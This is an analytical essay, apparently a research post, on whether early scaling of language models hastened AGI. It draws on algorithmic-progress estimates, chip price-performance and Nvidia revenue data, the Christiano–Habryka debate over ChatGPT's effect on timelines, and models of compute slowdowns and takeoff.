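Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain a much larger efficiency gain, 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. That figure extends a rate estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fitted a scaling law to published results for about 231 models, assuming that parameters and data become more effective at a steady yearly rate, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, since no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000, and warned that improvements might depend on scale.

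The two papers give very different estimates of the transformer's gain. Ho and colleagues put it at a factor of 6.6 for a budget of $10^{22}$ operations, with a 95 percent interval of 3.2 to 28.2, while the later experiments imply a factor of 352. The likely reason is that Ho and colleagues' main model gave every design the same scaling exponents. Compute was growing each year, so an advantage that grew with compute could look like steady progress over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, describes the extreme case, in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up. This method would still show algorithmic progress every year.

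Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out another possible bias: laboratories choose how much data to use partly according to how good their methods are. If those with better methods use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates yearly algorithmic progress. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in experiments with fixed algorithms but 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues, which would mean that their yearly rate is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the bias could run the other way if the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods. A ninefold correction also looks too large because, with gains compounding each year, it would reduce the whole estimate from 22,000 to about 3, less than the 7.9 measured directly in tiny models.

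In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho, joint first author on the original estimate, called Whitfill's point potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and gave considerable weight to scale-dependence. But he objected to "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, and to the lack of experiments on data and on training after the main run. His best guess, which includes that later training, is a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times.

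### How fast small models improved

On the first reading of these results, algorithmic progress would have been much slower without scaling. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares the two cases using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. The gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, but 155-fold with compute held at $10^{18}$ operations. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, which researchers already had in 2020.

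*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the period of the bet. It combined model recipes with text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ operations per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Over the six years, better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and better data a 12-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. Every recipe was a transformer, so the experiment does not replicate the LSTM comparison. It does support the finding that later refinements did little for small models, and shows that better data helped them a good deal more.

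Small models therefore improved without getting bigger, but they did so while other models were being scaled up. Companies and researchers built better text collections partly because large models had made them valuable. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. If so, some of the gains made during a pause would have shrunk once scaling began.

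### Which discoveries needed large runs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one.

| Innovation | Year | Operations used | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 1/7,900 |
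| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 1/3,300 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 1/560 |
| Tensor parallelism (splits a model across chips) | 2019 | $7.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 1/4.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | 1/3 |

The transformer's inventors needed one machine with eight chips. About half of the 36 innovations Barnett studied would have fitted under a cap set at GPT-2's training compute. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the true compute totals are higher, though researchers short of compute could also have used less.

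Chinchilla is the clearest case of a discovery that depended on scale. At $10^{20}$ operations the old rule wasted so little compute that nobody had much reason to question it, and checking it properly required training many fairly large models. Some other methods, such as ways of spreading a training run over thousands of processors, needed many chips at once but few operations. A field that trained only small models would have had little use for them.

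Like Chinchilla, training models to reason by rewarding correct answers probably helps more at larger scale. Forethought notes that the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and that small models level off early. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

### The stored-up jump

The second reading weakens the case for waiting. If researchers find a scale-dependent algorithm early but run it only on small models, most of its benefit remains unrealized. Forethought gives the example of an improvement worth a factor of 3 today that might be worth a factor of 100 if developers first applied it years later, with far more compute. The transformer was such an algorithm in 2020, and researchers would still have known about it after a pause.

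If affordable compute grows a thousandfold during the wait, the exponents above imply that the first full-sized transformer lowers the loss above the floor by 47 percent in one step. An LSTM would lower it by 37 percent, and would need about a 15,000-fold increase in compute to match the transformer's reduction. The transformer therefore makes a given amount of idle hardware more dangerous. An estimate of the jump from a transformer's scaling curve already includes this effect, so it should not be added as a second overhang. The effect is also modest for a short delay. The step from T5 to GPT-3 raised the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of only 1.9.

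Chinchilla could have added another jump. If developers had gone straight to $10^{25}$ operations with the old rule, the equation implies that they would have used more than 40 times as much compute as they needed, and correcting the mistake would have recovered that factor without new hardware. They might well have caught it beforehand, since DeepMind's experiments used about 1 percent as much compute as such a run. In that case, the gain would have come with the first large model instead of as a separate jump.

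Lack of practice, however, would have slowed a laboratory that attempted a thousandfold increase in compute after a long pause. Patel and Han argue that the main value of many model improvements was that they kept training from breaking down as models and clusters grew, which made larger amounts of compute usable. The laboratory would have had to solve those problems in quick succession before it could use all the idle hardware.

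These experiments can't show what researchers would have studied if large runs had been impossible. Barnett thinks scarcity might have pushed them towards methods that need few resources to develop and suit small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found gains of up to 3.5 from methods that work even with limited compute, so useful methods of this kind did exist. Work on them would have made the eventual jump larger only if the gains held at scale, and the ablations were too small to test that.

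## Chip prices and spending: how hardware would have developed

A laboratory that began scaling in 2025 instead of 2020 would have had better chips, more of them to buy and perhaps a far larger budget. The safety case for the early-scaling bet assumes that computing power accumulates whether or not AI developers use it. That is roughly true of how much computing power a dollar buys, much less true of how many AI chips the industry makes, and hardly true of how much anyone will pay for a single training run.

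### Performance per dollar

The longest record is Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, which covers 470 graphics chips (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, growing 33 percent a year. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, growing 40 percent a year. An older estimate of the doubling time, which the study lists for comparison, is 4.4 years.

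Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. This measure rose by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then rose sharply as buyers moved to Nvidia's newest generation, the GB200 and GB300.

| Chip | First sold | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
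|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia H100, at its 2023 price | 2022 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 2.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 5.7 |

Nvidia's chips improved in cost-effectiveness faster before GPT-3 than after it, which is evidence against crediting the faster recent growth to demand for language models. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. Only a factor of 3.7 of that came after the A100, which leaves roughly a factor of ten for the four years before GPT-3. The faster improvement in those years was largely due to Nvidia adding circuits specialised for neural networks.

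Prices also reflect what buyers are willing to pay. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so its customers pay about $4 for what costs $1 to produce. Epoch AI values Google's TPUs at what Google pays to have them made, which is much of the reason the TPU v6e looks 2.5 times better per dollar than the GB300. Demand for language models funds chip engineering, but it also lets Nvidia charge more. Without that demand, chips might have improved more slowly and sold for less.

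### The number of chips

Good counts of AI chips start only in 2022. For earlier years the best substitute is Nvidia's revenue from data centres. In fiscal 2021, which ended in January 2021, that revenue was just under $6.7 billion, up 124 percent, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Closes Out Q4 & FY2021 With Another Round of Record Earnings*. Part of the increase came from Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, but the computing business alone grew by almost 70 percent, mostly because of the A100 chip. Gaming was still the larger business, bringing in $2.5 billion in the last quarter of that fiscal year compared with $1.93 billion for data centres, according to Futurum Group's *Record Breaking Quarter and Year Wraps Up NVIDIA Fiscal 2021*.

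Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 93 percent of its total revenue. It had grown 56-fold since the quarter to January 2021, roughly doubling every year. Nvidia's other revenue was $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), up from about $3.1 billion in the earlier quarter.

Chip counts show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and its next large model, GPT-4, and that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Performance per dollar barely changed in 2023, so nearly all of that year's growth came from extra buying. Since then, performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year, which implies that spending on chips rose by about 68 percent a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*,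 published in 2025, split expected growth similarly, into a factor of 1.35 for better chips and 1.65 for more of them.

### Spending on the largest training run

Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates of the record cost of a training run, which rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, put the growth at about 2.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 3.5-fold. Growth may have slowed, since Poleg's chart shows only a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about twofold a year. But the leading laboratories now publish so little about their models that the chart may omit the most expensive ones.

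Training runs were growing fast before anyone scaled language models. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used for the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. If compute grew fivefold a year in the last five of those fifteen years, it must have grown about 3.7-fold a year in the first ten to average 4.1. The two figures cover different sets of models, so 3.7 is only a rough estimate.

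### Which trends needed language models

Nvidia released the A100 in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, so the chip's design can't have been a response to GPT-3. Its early buyers also mostly used it for work other than training models like GPT-3. In February 2021 Nvidia's chief executive, quoted by GfxSpeak, described sales to cloud companies and to thousands of firms across many industries. He was promoting the product, but a rough calculation supports his description. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022, nearly all before ChatGPT was released at the end of November. At a fifth of its rated speed, one A100 would need about 160 years to repeat GPT-3's training, so the chips sold in 2022 could have trained more than 4,000 GPT-3s in the following year. Cottier found only thirteen comparable models by September 2022. Even with a generous allowance for experiments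 and unpublished models, training them would have occupied no more than a few percent of the chips.

Google's TPUs are further evidence, because Google had been designing them for its own services for years before GPT-3. The H100 is more ambiguous. Nvidia sold the first 6,000 or so in the third quarter of 2022, so the chip would have existed without ChatGPT. But by then Nvidia had had two years to take account of GPT-3, and it gave the chip special support for transformers. The H100's sales are more revealing than its design, because after ChatGPT, quarterly sales of the same chip rose thirteenfold, from about 32,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023.

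Other customers would have kept the industry going. Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by 41 percent in fiscal 2021, though some of the gaming cards it sold went to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which stopped needing them in September 2022. Scientific computing also created demand for chips. The Summit supercomputer's 27,000 V100s would have cost about $270 million at the $10,000 apiece that Jones assumed in 2020, compared with his figure of $5 million for GPT-3.

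Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, may be the largest of these other uses. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's use went to recommendation, which would be around 5 percent of the world total. Some of this use is linked to language models, however, because recommendation systems are now large transformers and have benefited from the same research.

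How much smaller the industry would have been can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's accounts. If data-centre revenue had grown only as fast as the rest of Nvidia's business, it would have reached about $5 billion in the latest quarter. If it had grown 41 percent a year, as gaming revenue did in fiscal 2021, it would have reached $14 billion. Even growth of 70 percent a year for almost six years would have brought it to only $41 billion, well under half the actual figure. Though none of these figures is a forecast, they suggest that most AI chips made today exist because of language models.

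Spending on the largest training run is harder to guess. DeepMind had run expensive projects to play Go and StarCraft, and Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time. Somebody might have found another reason for a very large run. But those projects had no equivalent of the scaling laws to justify a budget ten times larger.

### The jump open to a late starter

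Suppose nobody scales language models for $t$ years while performance per dollar grows at a yearly rate $g$. The late starter then raises the budget for one training run from $B_0$ to $B_1$. Compute jumps by a factor of

$$J = (1+g)^t \times \frac{B_1}{B_0}$$

In round numbers, growth of 35 percent a year for five years gives a factor of 4.5, and raising the budget from $5 million to $500 million gives a factor of 100. The table uses better-founded figures, including Cottier's $12 million for GPT-3's final run. It keeps $500 million as the later budget, which fits the range in Poleg's chart. Because the factors multiply, the last column gives each one's share of the sum of their logarithms.

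| Growth in performance per dollar | Gain from five years of better chips | Gain from a larger budget | Total jump | Share due to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (round numbers) | 4.5 | 100 | 450 | 75% |
| 33% (all GPUs, 2006–2021) | 4.1 | 42 | 170 | 73% |
| 49% (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 7.3 | 42 | 310 | 65% |

The lower estimate of the gain from chips is probably closer, since a buyer who went from A100s in 2020 to GB300s in 2025 would have gained a factor of 3.7. Under either estimate, spending accounts for most of the jump. It also accounts for 78 percent of the growth that actually happened, since compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold.

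The totals may be too low. The largest training run on record, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, apparently for a budget within the same range. Part of the gap probably comes from accounting, since Jones's $5 million assumed that the chips lost all their value in a year, which makes GPT-3 look expensive beside later models. Better software and networks also get more out of chips than their rated speed suggests. A late starter might therefore have increased compute by anywhere from about 170-fold to more than a thousandfold, not counting better algorithms, some of which help more at larger scale.

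A late starter would probably have spread such a jump over a year or more. The largest AI supercomputers of 2025 had more than 100,000 chips. At $26,000 each, the H100's price that year, 100,000 chips cost $2.6 billion. If Nvidia had sold only $5 billion to $14 billion worth of data-centre equipment a quarter, one laboratory could have bought that many by taking between a fifth and a half of a quarter's output, but several rivals could not have done so at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, though the late starter could have rented existing machines in the meantime.

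The first laboratory to scale after a long pause would also have had to pay for experiments, with nobody to copy. Cottier estimated that the total compute for GPT-3 cost about four times as much as the final training run. Followers can in theory save on experiments by copying, but when Epoch AI looked for this saving at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it found signs of it only at MiniMax.

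### How much companies could have spent in 2020

Waiting adds only a factor of four to seven from better chips, and the rest of the overhang already existed. Jones reached his $100 billion a year for Google, Amazon and Microsoft by allowing each company about $20 billion for research and another $20 billion for capital investment. He thought such budgets could support a scale-up of up to 1,000 times in the very near term.

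Jones also thought compute was overpriced. On the usual assumptions, a petaflop-day ($10^{15}$ operations a second for a day) cost about $1,000 on a V100. A consumer graphics card could in theory do the same work for $25. He suspected that other bottlenecks made this unattainable, because otherwise someone would have trained a GPT-3 much sooner. He wrote that connecting 500,000 chips was a very different problem from connecting 500. He also expected chips to run out before money did, because several projects a hundred times the size of GPT-3 could have used up everything Nvidia was selling to data centres.

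In 2020, Jones thought a $1 billion run was plausible. Six years later, no run on Poleg's chart has cost that much, but the laboratories' total spending passed $1 billion long ago. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Companies were slower to spend than Jones had expected. A commenter on his post suggested that GPT-3 had used up one kind of overhang, roughly the amount an industrial research group could spend from its ordinary budget. A first large model in 2025 might have been funded the same way, in which case the first jump would have been only the four- to sevenfold gain from better chips. Spending in the hundreds of millions would have come after the model had impressed potential funders, though it could have come quickly, as it did in 2023.

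Companies have now used up much of the unspent money. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that wanted to multiply their AI budgets by a hundred today would need outside funding. In this respect the bet did what its defenders wanted, since spending rose over six years and many models instead of all at once.

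### Altman's chip plans and the supply of chips

The obvious objection is that scaling also enlarged the supply of chips. The standard example is Sam Altman, who by early 2024 was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. The essay *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* points out that if short timelines are safer because few spare chips exist, greatly expanding the supply makes little sense. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

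In the discussion under the essay, a defender of the plan imagined a world in which investors ignore AI for twenty years while the cost of compute halves every two or three. Compute would then be 256 times cheaper, $7 trillion worth would cost $27 billion, and sooner or later someone would try a huge network on it. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the plan look better than it should, because demand builds up computing power several times faster than falling prices do. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate it grows 256-fold in under five years.

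Demand has also led the industry to commit to future supply. Nvidia's orders with its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, and the total reaches $540 billion with Nvidia's commitments to customers included, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. Gaming cards mostly need neither, so few of the new factories for them would have made sense without AI.

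### Are chips in constant use still an overhang?

Defenders of early scaling reply that if developers put every new chip to use straight away and learn from the results, chip supply can grow enormously without opening a gap between the largest training run anyone has done and the largest anyone could do.

We can test this by estimating how large a training run existing chips could have supported. The table's estimates are for 90-day runs at a fifth of the chips' rated speed. The row for Nvidia's sales is calculated as if all the company's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2020, about $3 billion, came from V100s sold at $10,000 each. That overstates the number of V100s but leaves out earlier purchases and Google's TPUs.

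| Chips | Possible run (operations) | Largest known run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2020 | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | GPT-3 | 17 |
| A year of Nvidia's data-centre sales, to January 2020 | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | GPT-3 | 190 |
| Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in November 2026 | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | Grok 4 | 5 |
| All AI chips in operation, end of 2025 | $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ | Grok 4 | 50 |

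On both comparisons, the gap shrank to between a quarter and a third of its 2020 size, even though the supply of chips had grown enormously. It has probably shrunk further, because laboratories must have trained larger models than Grok 4 without publishing the details. The reply therefore largely succeeds on hardware overhang.

It doesn't succeed completely, because owners can switch busy chips to other work. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments and only a minority for final training runs. A laboratory willing to interrupt its products and experiments could therefore attempt a much larger run than usual. The five best-equipped laboratories also used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In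 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, so a single contract can move a lot of capacity.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation, so displacing every other user would have given them at most five to seven times as many. They would also have had to outbid those users in a tight market. Epoch AI notes that rental prices had risen by about 30 percent in 2026. It calculates that if the two companies keep growing a third faster than the industry, they will need about five years to reach 80 percent of the chips in operation.

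The reply fails for the kind of compute overhang that appears after AGI. Keeping chips busy gives no protection there, because a better algorithm makes every working chip more useful. The size of this overhang depends on the total number of chips, which scaling has raised enormously. Estimates from Nvidia's accounts suggest that data centres now spend between 2.6 and 21 times as much on its products each quarter as they would have without language models. The chips are also getting better at running finished models in particular. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The spending estimates use a baseline in which nobody trained large language models. If OpenAI alone had held back, and Google or DeepMind had scaled a year or so later, far less of the extra supply would be due to the bet.

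## Estimates and scenarios of how far the bet moved events

Cottier's six-month figure measures how much GPT-3 sped up two rival laboratories. The safety argument depends instead on how much sooner AGI arrives as a result. The two figures can differ greatly because a field that starts late may catch up. Guesses at the effect on AGI's arrival range from a few days to about five years, but they often concern different events.

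### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

In early 2023 Paul Christiano defended the work he had done at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Some safety researchers thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

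Christiano called this "totally unreasonable" and asked how much investment there was and how much it varied. Habryka worked it out as follows:

1. Total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, most of it probably inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.
2. It could differ by about 50 percent from one year to another, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation depended on which products took off, which leaves $50 billion to $125 billion.
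4. ChatGPT's $10 billion was therefore 8 to 20 percent of what products could explain, a reasonable share for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He accepted that $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent on that total. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

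He gave no formula for turning money into weeks, but a simple one comes close to his figures. Suppose investment grows by a factor of $G$ each year and a lasting increase by a share $x$ brings every later level of investment forward. The time gained is

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln G}$$

If investment triples every year, a 2 percent increase gains 0.9 weeks and a 5 percent increase gains 2.3 weeks. If it only doubles, the gains are 1.5 and 3.7 weeks. The formula treats money as the only limit on progress, so it overstates the gain if researchers or ideas are also scarce.

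Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and guessed that each dollar shortened timelines three to five times as much. That turns Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka then raised the estimate to 8 to 16 weeks to account for the chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race. The two men agreed on the $10 billion but still differed by a factor of four to eight.

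Habryka worried even more about which companies had joined the race. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and expected both to make regulation harder. Another participant pointed out that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs might make voters want regulation.

All these figures are for the release of ChatGPT in 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3. But Habryka also guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had raised investment more than the step from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's underlying model, to ChatGPT. Combined with his other estimates, this suggests that the early-scaling bet brought AGI forward by more than two to four months. Christiano likewise thought the serious case against safety-minded researchers at OpenAI was that they had helped train language models, and that RLHF mattered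 much less.

### Fundamentals or accidents

Christiano also raised an objection of principle, that other people could tell a similar story about Google's decision not to scale aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of transformers or the training of PaLM. If each of these gets credit for a huge change in investment, the total credit far exceeds the actual variation in investment. He wrote that the causes should explain "100% of the variance in AI investment, not 100000%".

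He later pointed out a flaw in this check that favoured Habryka. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically departs from its expected level by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each:

$$100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2 = (\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

If the effects themselves had to add up to $100 billion, there could be only ten of them. So a single release can matter more than Christiano allowed in his first objection. But the causes he listed are hardly independent. ChatGPT's release could set off a race with Google so quickly because Google already had LaMDA.

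Christiano said he and Habryka have a lasting difference in outlook, with Christiano giving more weight to fundamentals and Habryka seeing technology as more contingent and random. Christiano thought ChatGPT became a sensation because language models were already much better than the public realised. He argued that people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, so ChatGPT mostly brought forward investment that would have happened anyway. Habryka replied that in the year and a half after GPT-3's release, no laboratory aiming at capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. When Christiano said John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done it anyway, Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and that he wanted an example from outside that circle.

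During the debate, analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. User numbers measure demand for the product, not how long a similar one would have taken to appear without it. Microsoft then released Sydney, a chatbot in its Bing search engine, which behaved so erratically that Habryka called it economically unviable. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, so he took this as evidence that the method had been essential. Another participant blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not. The account of how Microsoft trained Sydney was itself a guess, so the case is weak evidence either way.

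Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, though not one of the top ten. He put the effect at a few tenths of a percent of the field's progress during those years. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which matches his estimate that he shortened timelines by "a few days".

### The safety community's effect on timelines

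In a separate discussion, Habryka made the much larger claim that people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He said he would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain.

Participants had very different ideas of what "quite large" meant. One had assumed people meant 10 to 40 years. Another put the speed-up at about five years in expectation and was very angry about it. In reply to the suggestion of more than a decade, a participant gave it perhaps a 3 percent chance, arguing that within ten years hardware would have become cheap enough for someone to try what laboratories were doing in 2023.

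The reader who had raised the question thought that the community had mostly changed when AGI research started. Even if the laboratories gave that research a ten-year head start, this reader expected a world without them to reach AGI less than four years after ours. Video game sales would still have funded powerful graphics chips, and a field that started late could make the easy improvements very quickly. The delay would be longer if much of the progress came from ideas that had to be found one after another. The history of algorithms is mixed on this point. Researchers invented the transformer on a single machine, but the Chinchilla correction needed many fairly large models.

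These numbers are much larger than Christiano's figure of a few days because they reflect the removal of three laboratories, one of them founded in 2010. The closest baseline is baseline 2, in which OpenAI never exists, but removing all three is a much larger change.

### Christiano's catch-up argument

Christiano also argued that most of the benefit of slowing AI down is later lost. If researchers avoid making models useful, people underestimate the models for longer and then correct the mistake abruptly. If researchers slow scaling itself, "you are then in for faster scaling later", starting from a lower level of spending. He thought it significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

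The reason is that a developer who reaches transformative AI with less spending has more room to scale up afterwards. If the most anyone could raise for one run were $100 billion, a developer who reached transformative AI at $10 billion could scale up another tenfold, while one who got there at $1 billion could scale up a hundredfold. Christiano also believes that most effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous. In the safety argument's notation, he thinks $v$, the worth of a month of takeoff measured in ordinary months, is high.

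According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. Restraint by one company easily meets the first condition because the company or a rival can end it at any time, but an agreement that lets compute rise gradually would not.

Whether the second condition holds depends on how much the late starter wants to buy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a laboratory must wait for hardware:

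| Investment in compute | What the laboratory must do | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

A laboratory that had held back since 2020 could therefore make up the first hundredfold increase within months if the chips were for sale. Beyond about $1 billion, construction would slow it down no matter how much money it had. Christiano's argument is strongest for the early part of the catch-up, when models are least dangerous, and weaker for the later part, which worries him most.

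### Models of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a rule that if compute grows half as fast, AI's abilities also grow half as fast. They measure ability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

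In their model, time horizon is a power of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, $A$. Algorithms improve through experiments that use compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\beta$ means ideas can get harder to find. When compute grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ soon settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. Everything then grows in proportion to compute. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon, although the curve levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

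Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the rule predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of the bet's effect. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the earlier trend was perhaps 3.7-fold. If the old trend had continued, time horizon would have grown $\ln 3.7/\ln 5 \approx 0.81$ times as fast, and the progress made from 2020 to 2026 would have taken 7.4 years instead of six, a delay of about 17 months. This estimate attributes all of the faster growth to the bet, including the part Google and others would have produced anyway, so it better describes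 the effect of the whole field's scaling than of OpenAI's alone.

In this model, the delay lasts only while spending stays low. If compute later jumps back to its original path, algorithms make up most of the lost progress within months, because recent experiments matter most when compute grows fast. The equation therefore supports Christiano's view of catch-up, but it omits lead times and any engineering skill that a laboratory could acquire only by training large models.

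The model's most doubtful assumption is that compute alone limits research. Adding human researchers hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth still reduces the growth of time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50. AI systems that do research are a bigger problem, because the model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing more compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They now expect fully automated AI research at some point in 2027. The model's rule was fitted to the years up to 2025 and may not hold for long afterwards.

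Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does let AI speed up AI research. The model follows takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months even during a pause. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a year's wait doubles the speed at every later stage. If laboratories wait $w$ months just before takeoff, the equations imply a takeoff of $T$ months, where

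$$2^{w/12}\left(2^{T/12}-1\right) = 2^{18/12}-1$$

| Wait before takeoff (months) | Length of takeoff (months) | Delay to the end of takeoff (months) | Waiting is worse if $v$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 | – |
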